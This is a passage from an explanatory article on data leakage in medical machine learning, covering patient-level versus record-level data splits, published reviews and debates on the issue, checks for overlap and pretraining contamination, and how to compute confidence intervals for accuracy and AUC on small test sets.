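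Reviews of Alzheimer's research give a wider range. Wen and colleagues found possible leakage in more than half of the MRI studies they surveyed, according to Ullah and colleagues. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) examined 44 studies and rated only six as having a high risk of leakage. They rated 27 as low risk and 11 as moderate, mostly because the descriptions in those 11 were incomplete.

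Part of the difference comes from how Young and colleagues chose and rated papers. They included only studies that described their data handling in enough detail to assess, which excludes many of the papers most likely to contain a hidden error. But their high-risk group also includes papers with different faults, such as having no held-out data. Six of 44 is therefore not an estimate of how often researchers split by record.

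They also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67 per cent in 2016–2019 to 9.5 per cent in 2022–2023, while the share that split by patient rose from 33 to 71 per cent. But the first period contains three studies, two of them high-risk, and the 9.5 per cent matches two studies out of 21. That leaves at most two high-risk studies among the 19 from 2020 and 2021, which is about the same rate. Practice may well have improved since the earliest papers, but these numbers show no further improvement after 2020.

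Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues (2026), in *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, reviewed 46 studies that used the same public EEG recordings, from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy controls. They ranked the studies by the quality of their evaluation, placing 12 in the top tier, 12 in the middle and 22 at the bottom. By their assessment, 11 of the 46 studies allowed segments from the same person on both sides of the split. The true number may be higher, because the descriptions of several others are ambiguous.

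### What differences between papers can show

Both recent reviews found that reported accuracy was higher in studies with weaker evaluation. In the 44 Alzheimer's studies, mean accuracy was 78.5 per cent at low risk of leakage, 91.3 per cent at moderate risk and 97.1 per cent at high risk. In the AHEPA studies, mean accuracy at distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls was 82 per cent in the top tier, 89 per cent in the middle tier and 97 per cent in the bottom tier.

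The AHEPA comparison is the more informative of the two because every study drew on the same 88 people. The difference between the top and bottom tiers was larger for harder tasks. It was 15 points for Alzheimer's disease against controls, 19 for frontotemporal dementia against controls, and 23 when a model had to tell all three groups apart. One would expect this pattern from leakage, because it can raise a low score more than a high one.

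But comparing the tiers does not isolate the effect of the split, because Miltiadous and colleagues also placed studies in the bottom tier for other reasons, such as selecting features using all the data, including the test patients. Ten of the studies that they marked as having the same person's data in both the training and test sets reported an accuracy for Alzheimer's disease against controls, with an average of about 98 per cent. Ten others in the bottom tier, which they did not mark for this error, averaged 96 per cent. If those assessments are right, most of the gap between the tiers would have remained even if every researcher had split by patient.

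In the controlled experiment on the retinal photographs, splitting at random inflated the AUC by about 0.01. Comparing published papers on the same photographs would suggest 0.02 to 0.06, because studies that split at random report AUCs between 0.93 and 0.97, according to Ullah and colleagues, whose own patient-level model reached 0.91. The rest of that gap presumably comes from differences in labels, models and test patients.

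A similar caution applies to the leukaemia images. Studies that split the images at random report accuracies of up to 98 per cent, while Albzour's best model reached 82 per cent on new people. Albzour considers that gap consistent with leakage, but one of the random-split studies reported only 86 per cent, and the measured effect of the split was 0.04 in AUC, for simpler models. Nobody will know how much of the 16-point gap is due to the split until someone retrains the high-scoring models using separate patients for training and testing.

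## Is the patient always the right unit to split on?

All these comparisons treat the score from the patient-level split as the correct one. Max Little, a mathematician who peer-reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, disputed this. In 2017 the journal published his objections with comments from a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues, under the title *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*.

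### The 2017 exchange

Little accepted that a flexible model can learn to recognise people and so appear far too accurate, but disputed that splitting by patient is the remedy. Cross-validation theory usually assumes that the records are independent and come from the same distribution. Little described a "mixture model" in which this holds even though the records cluster by patient. Each patient has their own distribution of feature values, and every record is a separate draw from one of these distributions. Dividing such records at random gives training and test sets with the same distribution, but dividing them by patient draws the two sets from different people's distributions. Little concluded that a patient-level split therefore breaks the assumption and does not give a reliable estimate of the error.

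As evidence, Little used voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, each person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, so holding out any one person created a mismatch between the training and test data. Yet successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. Little took this to mean that the recordings were independent, which would remove the main reason for keeping each person's recordings together.

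Little also offered another explanation for low patient-level scores. If the held-out patient shows the disease in a way that nobody in the training set does, the model could not have learned that pattern. It then underfits, missing part of the real relationship between the features and the disease. The gap between the two scores might therefore come from underfitting, which lowers the patient-level score, instead of identity confounding, which raises the other one.

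Finally, Little worried that readers might trust a confounded result because the researchers had used the prescribed split. For example, if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age, and a patient-level split will not prevent it. Little suggested trying both splits and, if the scores differ unexpectedly, finding and removing the confounding factor.

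Varoquaux agreed that changing the split only measures the effect of a confounding factor, and that it can lead to underfitting. But for a clinical model, Varoquaux argued, the intended use should determine the split. If Z stands for the patient's identity, there are two different quantities to estimate:

new patients: the expected score, averaged over all patients Z in the population

known patients: the expected score, given the particular patients Z already in the data

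In statistical terms, the first expectation is marginal with respect to Z and the second is conditional on Z. To estimate the first, researchers must keep all of a patient's records on one side of the split. To estimate the second, they must put some of each patient's records on both sides, because the model will know the patient's past when doctors use it. (Varoquaux also advised against testing on one case at a time, because such small test sets measure error poorly.)

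Saeb and colleagues made three points in reply. The first was that a diagnostic model has to generalise from people with a known diagnosis to people whose diagnosis is unknown, and a patient-level split reproduces this situation. They wrote that with a record-level split and a small group, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

Second, they maintained that a patient-level split does estimate the error on new patients if the study recruits at random from the target population. They conceded that developers who have seen the results for the test patients may adjust the model to suit those patients, but this makes the score too good rather than too bad.

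Third, they expected the record-level score to be biased whenever the data contain anything specific to the person. A model might in theory be unable to learn this personal component, but they had seen no sign of that in years of work with biomedical data. They said they would want to bet against any start-ups that resulted if researchers kept using record-level splits for diagnosis.

### New recordings or new patients?

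Little's premises are consistent, but they fit only one kind of use, which is making predictions on new recordings of patients already in the study. In the hypothetical study, a fresh draw from the mixture means choosing one of the 200 patients at random and recording that person again. A record-level split estimates accuracy on such recordings. For a diagnosis that does not change, this accuracy is not very useful, because the clinic already knows those patients' diagnoses. The clinic needs to diagnose new patients, whose distributions are not part of the mixture.

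The mismatch that Little objected to is therefore part of the task, because a new patient's recordings will also differ from those of the training patients. If the study recruited its patients at random, the held-out patients differ from the training patients in the same way that future patients will, so their average score is a fair estimate of θ. Little's finding that each person's voice has its own distribution is not evidence against this, because both sides of the dispute expect it.

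The low correlation between successive recordings also does not show that recordings from the same patient are independent. Suppose that patients' average symptom scores have a variance of 4, and that each patient's scores vary randomly around their own average with a variance of 1. Within each patient, successive scores are uncorrelated, as in Little's data. Across the population, however, two scores from the same patient have a correlation of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, because both depend on that patient's average. Little's check measured only variation around each person's own average, so it could not detect this dependence.

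Either split can be right, depending on whether the model will be used on existing or new patients. In the same example, a model that has learned only each patient's average has a mean squared error of about 1 on new scores from those patients. For a new patient, it can only guess the population average, and the error is about 5. A record-level split would give an error of about 1, and a patient-level split about 5. A clinic that wants to follow its existing patients' symptoms needs something close to the record-level figure. Little's voice data came from a study of this kind, on monitoring the progression of Parkinson's disease remotely.

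Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved that cross-validation is unbiased if the test records are related to the training records in the same way that future cases will be, ignoring the small effect of training on slightly less data. They agree with Little that correlation between records does not by itself make a record-level split wrong, and they criticise other researchers for assuming that it does. A record-level split meets the condition when the model is meant for the same patients, but not when it is meant for new ones, because the training data contain information about the test patients that will be missing in real use.

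Rabinowicz and Rosset also derived a correction for the second case, based on how much more closely predictions follow outcomes in cross-validation than they would in real use. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it from squared error to other measures, including the share of cases misclassified. But both papers assume that predictor values are independent from one record to the next. Recordings with features that identify the patient violate this assumption, so the correction can't readily replace splitting by patient.

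One of the simulations by Chaibub Neto and colleagues described earlier follows Little's mixture exactly, because people differed only in their averages. The record-level split gave an AUC of 0.89, but no model could have done better than 0.5 on new people.

### Shuffling the diagnoses

This still leaves the question of underfitting in real data, where nobody knows the true error. Chaibub Neto and colleagues designed a permutation test to help answer it. In the hypothetical study, it would work as follows:

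1. Divide the 10,000 recordings at random into a training and a test set, train the model and calculate its AUC on the test set.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the 200 patients. All 50 recordings from a patient receive the same new label, which may be wrong.
3. Keep the same division of the recordings. Train a new model with the shuffled labels, and calculate its AUC against the shuffled labels in the test set.
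4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000, and collect the AUCs.

A model can still beat chance by recognising patients, as with the brain scans that had randomly assigned diagnoses. If the AUCs from step 4 centre well above 0.5, the model can do this, but if they centre on 0.5, there is no sign of it.

If the AUC from step 1 is higher than nearly all the shuffled AUCs, the model has probably learned something about the disease as well. The p-value is the share of shuffled AUCs that are at least as high as the one from step 1.

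The test separates the two explanations because shuffled data contain no disease pattern to learn. Underfitting may lower a patient-level score, but it cannot explain a record-level score above 0.5 when the labels are random.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to the mPower smartphone data, starting with 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 men of the same ages without it. For the voice recordings, the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95, and the AUC with the real diagnoses was also 0.95. They report that 58 per cent of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the real one, so the model's high AUC was not evidence that it could detect Parkinson's disease.

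The participants had also done a task that involved tapping the phone's screen. Here too the AUCs for shuffled diagnoses were well above 0.5, but only 1.4 per cent of them reached the AUC for the real diagnoses, so the model had learned something about the disease as well as the participants' identities. With a patient-level split, the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.055) and varied much more from one random split to another.

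That would follow from Little's underfitting argument, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues accept that some underfitting probably occurred. When they increased the tapping group from 22 people to 48 and then 290, the patient-level models detected the disease much more reliably. But even after training on 120 people, the voice models could not detect the disease in new people. Underfitting is therefore a problem in small groups, but it cannot explain an AUC of 0.95 for random diagnoses.

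A patient-level score is still valid when the model underfits. A model trained on 11 people that misses part of the pattern will also miss it in the clinic, so its low score is fair. That score is little guide to how well a model trained on more people could perform, and the way to fix the underfitting is to recruit more patients.

The autism study by Cavallo and colleagues is a second case. When they shuffled the diagnoses by child and kept the record-level split, every shuffled version scored above 50 per cent, and the perfect score with the real diagnoses was not clearly higher (p = 0.17). With the patient-level split, the shuffled scores centred on 50 per cent, and the real score of 75 per cent was clearly higher (p = 0.01).

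In this study, the patient-level split revealed a real difference between the groups more clearly, because the record-level scores were so close to the maximum that knowledge of autism could hardly raise them. If splitting by patient mainly hid genuine patterns, one would expect the opposite.

### What the shuffling test cannot do

The test requires a single label per patient, so researchers cannot shuffle whole patients this way if disease severity changes between recordings or each person performs several activities. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted forms of shuffling might work, but leave this for later research.

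The test also does not measure how much identity has inflated the score. In one simulation, people differed systematically only in whether they had the disease, yet the shuffled AUCs still centred on 0.55. This can happen when a shuffle gives most of the people with the disease the same label by chance, because the disease then helps the model predict the shuffled labels. Subtracting 0.5 from the centre of the shuffled AUCs would therefore not give the inflation due to identity.

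Other confounding factors need separate treatment. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched participants by age because their model might otherwise have learned to tell old from young, and this would have counted as detecting the disease in the test. A poorly tuned model may fail the test even when the data contain a signal.

In their first account of the method, Chaibub Neto and colleagues allowed researchers to keep a record-level split if a formal version of the test found no identity confounding. In their simulations, that version required training 300,000 models, with 300 label shuffles for each of 1,000 rearrangements of the features. A real data set is also unlikely to pass. In their six simulated examples, identity confounding was absent only when every record from every person came from the same distribution, so patients and healthy people did not differ. For diagnosis, it is simpler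 to split by patient from the start. The test is more useful for judging a study that has already split by record.

### Matching the split to the use

Saeb and colleagues did not recommend a patient-level split for every purpose. Their original paper distinguished between diagnosing new people, predicting a known person's future state, and moving a model to another clinic. The table adds two more situations.

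| The model will be used for | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at a similar clinic | Some patients | Other patients |
| Known patients at a later time | Each patient's earlier records | The same patients' later records |
| New patients who first provide a calibration recording | Some patients, plus the start of each test patient's recording | The rest of the test patients' recordings |
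| Patients at a new hospital | Some hospitals | Other hospitals |
| People with no relatives in the training data | Some families | Other families |

### When a patient-level split is too strict

When a model will be used on patients it already has data from, a patient-level split withholds information that it will have in practice. But a random record-level split is wrong here too, as Saeb and colleagues pointed out, because it lets the model train on recordings made after the one it is predicting. Suppose a patient in the hypothetical study gets worse around the 30th recording. If recordings 29 and 31 are in the training set, the model can use both to infer the 30th. In real use, it would have only the first 29.

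Recordings made close together in time can also share features that have nothing to do with the patient's condition. In EEG, these include slow signal drift and changes in the contact between electrodes and skin. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends holding out whole sessions or blocks when a model is tested on people it was trained on, and holding out whole people when it is tested on new ones.

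Some studies report both kinds of result, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) describes one evaluation for a "calibrated, known individual" and another for people who are not in the model's training data. The first evaluation tests the model on each of five parts of a person's recording in turn. The model therefore sometimes trains on later data than it is tested on, so the evaluation does not strictly measure prediction of the future.

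Even with the correct split, a high score for known patients may mean little. In the symptom example, each patient's average alone explains 80 per cent of the variance. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that people's own averages explained more than 80 per cent of the variance in real data for some measures of mood.

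They therefore proposed comparing each model with a "personal baseline", which always predicts the person's usual state. They tried to predict daily stress and happiness from the phone locations of 15 people in one data set and 31 in another. A model trained separately for each person was wrong about happiness on 18.7 per cent of days, while the personal baseline was wrong on 16.5 per cent. The model was not significantly better than the baseline in any of six comparisons. About 77 per cent of the publications they reviewed did not report a personal baseline.

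*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports a similar result for seven mobile-health data sets. The best simple prediction was the user's last answer for four data sets and the user's average for the other three. Machine learning models without careful tuning sometimes did no better than these simple predictions.

A wearable device may ask a new user to sit still for a short time so that it can adapt to that person. A strict patient-level split would underrate such a device because it leaves out this calibration. *Cylindrical Geodesic Flow Matching for Quasiperiodic Physiological Signal Transformation* (2026), which concerns converting one body signal into another, keeps the test people out of the main training, lets the model adapt to the earliest part of each test person's recording, and scores it only on what follows. Choosing the calibration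 segments at random would let the model adapt to later data.

### When a patient-level split is too lenient

A patient-level split within one hospital does not show how well the model will do at another, as the T-MACS example showed. Varoquaux described a study of brain images from several sites in which the researchers held out whole sites to test whether the diagnostic patterns would carry over to new sites.

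A model may be used on a different population as well as in a different place. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* tested a model that predicts whether people with established schizophrenia will go into remission. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.16 in that group and 0.23 among people with a first episode of psychosis. The model underestimated the risk of non-remission in the first group and overestimated it in the second. A model built on first-episode patients had a gap of 0.18 in both groups, but its errors also changed direction between them. Splitting patients within a single group would not have revealed either change of direction.

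Relatives had a much smaller effect than the duplicated participants described earlier, at least in the brain-scan data that Rosenblatt and colleagues examined. In their main data set, allowing members of one family on both sides of the split left the correlation between predicted and actual values unchanged for age and reasoning, and raised it by 0.02 for attention problems. Most participants had no relatives in the data, so there was little chance of leakage. The researchers then tested 563 pairs of twins from a second data set, and the correlation rose by 0.04 for age and by 0.02 for the other two measures.

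These results come from linear models of brain connections, and the effect could be larger for data in which relatives are more alike, such as genetic data. Keeping families together takes little effort when the researchers know who is related, so even a small expected benefit justifies it.

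## How is a patient-level split made and checked?

A patient-level split is easy to make if every record has a reliable patient identifier and the researchers divide the patients before any step that combines data from several of them. When a split fails, it is usually because one of these conditions was not met.

### The order of the steps

Suppose that 80 of the 200 patients in the hypothetical study have the disease, and that two clinics made the recordings. The researchers could proceed as follows:

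1. Make a list with one row per patient, giving the identifier, diagnosis and clinic. Each of the 10,000 recordings must match exactly one row.
2. Group the patients by clinic and diagnosis. Within each group, assign 60 per cent at random to the training set, 20 per cent to the validation set and 20 per cent to the test set.
3. Save the assignments in a file that all later steps use.
4. Cut the recordings into shorter segments, if the model needs them. Each segment goes to the same set as its patient.
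5. Fit the preprocessing on the training patients only, then apply it unchanged to the others.
6. Augment or oversample the training set only.

Step 2 would give these numbers of patients:

| Clinic and diagnosis | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, disease | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Clinic A, healthy | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| Clinic B, disease | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Clinic B, healthy | 30 | 10 | 10 |
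| All | 120 | 40 | 40 |

If the researchers drew the 40 test patients without grouping them first, the number with the disease would usually fall between about 11 and 21.

Step 5 concerns only operations that use many records, such as scaling a feature by its average, filling in missing values or selecting features. Doing these on all 200 patients lets the test patients influence the model. Sasse and colleagues distinguish them from operations on a single record, such as filtering noise out of one recording, which are safe at any point.

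Augmentation adds altered copies of records, such as slightly rotated images, and oversampling adds records of the rarer class. Some oversampling methods blend two existing records into a new one. Applying such a method before the split could blend a test patient's record with a training patient's. It would also put artificial records into the test set, which should represent real patients.

Stratifying by diagnosis is harder when one patient has several labels. Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, used 5,300 X-rays of single teeth from 3,243 patients. The teeth fell into four classes, and 1,293 patients had teeth in more than one. They used cross-validation that kept each patient in one fold and the class proportions roughly equal across folds. They set aside 15 per cent of each fold's training data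 for early stopping, again keeping each patient's images together. They augmented only the training images.

### Checking for overlap

The basic check compares the lists of identifiers. No identifier may appear in two sets, and the sets must add up to 200 patients and 10,000 recordings. In *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection*, Işık and Eren (2026) had their program check for shared patients before training began.

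Checking the split once at the start may not be enough, because labelled data can enter at several points. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes two such errors in a study of 21 recorded medical consultations with 19 child patients. A language model rated each recording after reading a few labelled examples. The researchers had excluded the recording under test from the examples, but in three cases the examples included another recording of the same patient. They had also used the language model's saved ratings to train a second model. For three of the 19 test patients, labelled examples from that patient had influenced the saved ratings of the training patients. Checking only the final prediction would have missed this second error, because the test patient's own rating did not use those examples.

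If researchers discover an overlap after training, they can sometimes correct the score by removing the affected test records. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training set. Removing those 18 raised the F1 score (which combines the share of events found with the share of alarms that are correct) by 0.5 to 2 points in all nine models. The overlap had therefore not visibly inflated the scores, although 18 notes could not have changed them much. This correction would not work after a record-level split of the hypothetical study, because nearly every test recording would have to be removed.

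### Missing and ambiguous identifiers

An identifier may refer to something other than a person. *Liver cancer segmentator* reports a split "at the examination (patient) level", but these levels are the same only if each patient had one examination.

Li and Oluwadare found a different ambiguity in the patient identifiers for the brain-tumour slices described earlier. Some of the 233 identifiers differ only in a letter at the end, so they might belong to the same patient. Dropping the letters would leave 209 identifiers. Of the groups merged this way, 16, containing 734 slices, would be spread across more than one fold of the supposedly patient-level split. The dataset's creator advised treating all 233 as different people, but Li and Oluwadare did not have the original hospital files to confirm this.

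If the advice is wrong, the patient-level scores are probably somewhat too high and the measured inflation too low. When Li and Oluwadare left out the 734 slices, the gap for one network rose from 4.3 to 5.0 points. This is consistent with the advice being wrong but does not confirm it, because the excluded slices all show the same type of tumour, so removing them also changed the mix of cases.

When it is unclear whether two identifiers belong to the same patient, it is safer to treat them as one patient. Treating them as two could put the same person's records on both sides of the split, while merging two different patients by mistake makes the split only slightly less flexible.

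When datasets from two hospitals are merged, two different people may both be "patient 17", so the researchers should add the hospital's name to each number. The same person may also appear in both datasets under different numbers, and comparing identifiers won't reveal this.

### The audit of public brain-tumour scans

In October 2026, Vangala, Guda and colleagues published *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, an audit of three widely used public collections of brain MRI images. The largest, Nickparvar, has an official split of 5,600 training and 1,600 test images but no patient identifiers. Its creator assembled it from three older collections, including the one Li and Oluwadare used, whose 3,064 slices come from only 233 patients and still have patient identifiers.

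Vangala and colleagues recovered patient identities by reducing every image to 64 by 64 pixels and calculating its correlation with each of the 3,064 original slices. If the correlation was at least 0.98, they treated the two as the same image and copied the patient key. They traced 201 of the 1,600 test images (12.6 per cent) to a patient. For 192 of these (95.5 per cent), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. None of the 400 test images without a tumour matched, as expected, because they come from a different collection.

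The 95.5 per cent therefore describes an eighth of the test set, and the figure for the rest cannot be determined from the audit. However, one would expect a figure this high from a random split of the images. With about 13 slices per patient and more than three quarters of all images in the training set, a patient with one slice in the test set will almost always have others in the training set.

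The researchers also found 460 test images with a near-identical copy in the training set. They trained nine types of network and scored each on the test set with and without those images. On average, balanced accuracy was 0.009 higher without them, and the best network scored 0.950 both times. Vangala and colleagues suggest that the networks had not memorised individual images, or that the copied images were harder than the others.

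The researchers removed copies of the same image but kept different slices from patients who were also in the training set. They did not test the model without those patients, so this result does not show that patient overlap is harmless. Li and Oluwadare's comparison is better evidence. Separating the patients lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points on the original slices, where the same kind of search had found no exact duplicates.

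Duplicates are hard to detect because different scans of the same body part look alike. Vangala and colleagues tried a common method that reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes. In a set of chest X-rays, it flagged 93 per cent of the test images as duplicates, while exact file comparison and the correlation method found none. The correlation method was also stable on the brain images, where raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the number of matches only from 460 to 432.

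Duplicates can also undermine an external validation. Of the 3,264 images in SARTAJ, another of the three collections, 83 per cent also occur in Nickparvar. A team that trains on Nickparvar and tests on SARTAJ is therefore testing mostly on images from the training collection. When Vangala and colleagues removed the shared images, only 559 SARTAJ images remained.

### Pretrained models

Many medical models now start from a network that other researchers pretrained on a large archive. That archive may include the test patients, and comparing identifiers across the study's own training, validation and test sets would not reveal this.

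How much this matters depends partly on what the pretraining data contained. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) compares the pretraining data of several EEG models with each test dataset. One model, LaBraM, had most likely trained on signals from the ten test patients, but it never trained on their labels, so it could not have learned their diagnoses this way. It may still represent their signals better than those of patients absent from its pretraining data.

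Models that answer questions about tissue images can learn more about each patient, because their training data include text about that patient. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patients in eight training collections and four test sets, all drawn at least partly from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of tumour samples. One training collection contained 83 to 100 per cent of the patients in each test set. Another shared no patients with one of the test sets, but every patient in that test set came from a hospital that had also supplied training patients.

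Zhang and colleagues report that one model scored 3 to 8 points higher on patients in its training data than on new patients. The evidence for this gap is weak. In the largest comparison, the model was right on 66 per cent of 325 cases from patients in its training data and 62 per cent of 58 cases from new patients, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Evidence from other pretrained models is mixed. *EEG-Language Pretraining for Highly Label-Efficient Clinical Phenotyping* (2024) pretrained a network on EEG recordings paired with clinical reports, and included some of its labelled patients in that pretraining. Repeating the analysis with patients the network had never seen gave very similar results. In *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), by contrast, a network called REMEDIS fell from 97 per cent balanced accuracy on TCGA to 79 per cent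 on outside data when distinguishing types of kidney cancer, while the paper's own model, UNI, rose from 95 to 96 per cent. The paper attributes drops like REMEDIS's to testing a network on the source of its pretraining data. But REMEDIS may have learned features specific to TCGA images, which would help it on any patient from that archive, including those absent from its pretraining data.

The surest remedy is to set the test patients aside before pretraining. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided a hospital archive by patient identifier, pretrained on 282,693 patients and kept 35,183 for later evaluation. They rejected a split by date, which some earlier studies had used, because a patient with scans before and after the cutoff would be in both sets.

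Işık and Eren compared three ways of keeping test patients out of pretraining: a network pretrained only on everyday photographs, one pretrained on chest X-rays of patients who were not in the main study, and a separate network for each cross-validation fold, pretrained without that fold's test patients. For detecting that a finding had resolved, the AUCs differed by only 0.02 on average, so in this case the simplest option performed about as well as the others.

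*Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) removes all recordings in the test datasets from the pretraining archive. If the archive holds other recordings of the same patients, those remain in the pretraining data, so this is weaker than removing the patients entirely.

Researchers who use someone else's network can't redo its pretraining, but they can test how much their conclusions depend on it. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026) compared 34 pretrained networks, then repeated the analysis without the datasets known to be in any network's pretraining data. A further analysis used only datasets that require a person to approve access, because developers who collect images from the open web are unlikely to have them.

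Some developers do not disclose their pretraining data. *EarlyDx* (2026) gave language models the first half of the findings in hospital X-ray reports and compared their continuations with the real text. Two commercial models reproduced a few short phrases. This was too little to prove memorisation, but the test could not rule out that the models had trained on the reports. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) warns that methods for detecting such exposure give too many false positives to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. In the hypothetical study, the recordings could not have been in the pretraining data if they had never left the two clinics.

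### Leakage that survives the split

A model tested only on patients who were not in its training set can still use information that a doctor would not have. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed this with records of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database. They trained three models to predict whether a patient would die during the current hospital stay. They divided the stays by date and excluded from the validation and test sets anyone who also had a stay in the training set.

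The only inputs were the diagnostic codes for the same stay, which the hospital finalised after discharge. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976. The most informative codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, so the models were partly predicting the outcome from a record of how the stay had ended. Most of this information would not exist on the day of admission, when a prediction might be useful.

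Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within a hospital stay. In 37 of them (40 per cent), the inputs included such codes, although according to the database's documentation they date from after discharge. The review does not show how much the codes raised measured performance in each of the 37 studies, since most models also have other inputs.

To prevent this, the researchers recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data that was in the record by then. A code marked "present on admission" may not meet this condition, because staff add that mark after they have assigned the code.

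The brain-tumour collections contain another leak, which no patient-level split would remove. Because the tumour-free images in Nickparvar come from a different source, Vangala and colleagues could separate them from the tumour images with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 using only file properties such as size, dimensions and compression settings. The best network, which analysed only the images themselves, reached 0.989, but images from different sources can also differ in sharpness, brightness and framing. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise tumours. This test of file properties takes minutes, and on the official chest X-ray test set it did no better than chance.

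## How uncertain is a score from a small set of test patients?

Suppose the researchers in the hypothetical study have split their patients correctly and found no leakage. Their model classifies 34 of the 40 test patients correctly, an accuracy of 85 per cent. Another 40 patients from the same clinics would probably have given a somewhat different figure. For the most common scores, a short formula gives a good estimate of the likely size of such differences.

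### The standard error of an accuracy

Give each test patient a 1 if the model's verdict is correct and a 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right about a share p of all patients in the population, one patient's result has a variance of p(1 − p). The results of n independent patients add up to a total with a variance of np(1 − p). The accuracy is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

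standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In about 95 per cent of studies, the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The researchers don't know p, so they put the observed accuracy in its place. For an observed accuracy of 85 per cent and one record per patient, the formula gives:

| Test patients | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.6 points | 74–96% (±11 points) |
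| 100 | 3.6 points | 78–92% (±7 points) |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 83–87% (±2 points) |

With 40 patients, the result is compatible with a model that misclassifies one patient in four and with one that misclassifies one in 25.

Statisticians call this the Wald interval, and it breaks down near 100 per cent. If the model classified all 40 patients correctly, p(1 − p) would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed accuracy. It includes every p that satisfies

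|observed accuracy − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 40 correct verdicts out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 91 to 100 per cent. For 34 out of 40, it runs from 71 to 93 per cent, a little lower than the Wald interval.

### The standard error of an AUC

The AUC needs a different formula because it is a share of pairs. A test set with 16 sick and 24 healthy patients contains 384 pairs, but each patient belongs to many of them, so the pairs are not independent. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that allows for this. For an AUC of A, with n₁ events (patients with the outcome) and n₀ non-events, it is

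standard error = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)}

- Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score higher than one random patient without it. It is approximately A ÷ (2 − A).
- Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with the outcome scores higher than two random patients without it. It is approximately 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

The approximations assume that the model's scores follow a negative exponential distribution, a steadily falling curve. Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed.

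Take an AUC of 0.80 from 20 events and 80 non-events. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so the standard error is

√{[0.16 + 19 × 0.0267 + 79 × 0.0711] ÷ 1,600} = 0.063

With 20 events and 80 non-events, a score of 0.80 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.68 to 0.92. With 200 events and 800 non-events, the interval narrows to 0.76 to 0.84.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the AUC from the smaller test set comes from the last term, 79 × 0.0711. Divided by 1,600, this term is almost the same as 0.0711 ÷ 20, so it depends almost entirely on the number of patients with the outcome. Adding 20 more of these patients would narrow the interval from ±0.123 to ±0.090, whereas adding 720 patients without the outcome would narrow it only to ±0.117. The total number of test patients is therefore a poor guide to the precision of the AUC when a disease is rare.

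The hypothetical study has 16 test patients with the disease and 24 without. If its AUC were 0.80, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.95. If its AUC were 0.95, the formula would give an interval from 0.87 to 1.03, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that estimates close to 1 have a skewed distribution, which makes an asymmetric interval more suitable.

### Why records do not count as patients

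The 40 test patients contributed 2,000 recordings, but recordings from the same patient are not independent. A model that misclassifies an unusual voice once will probably misclassify most of that patient's recordings. Suppose the researchers score every recording separately and the model classifies 85 per cent of them correctly. With n = 2,000, the usual formula gives an interval of ±1.6 points around that accuracy, but the formula assumes independent results.

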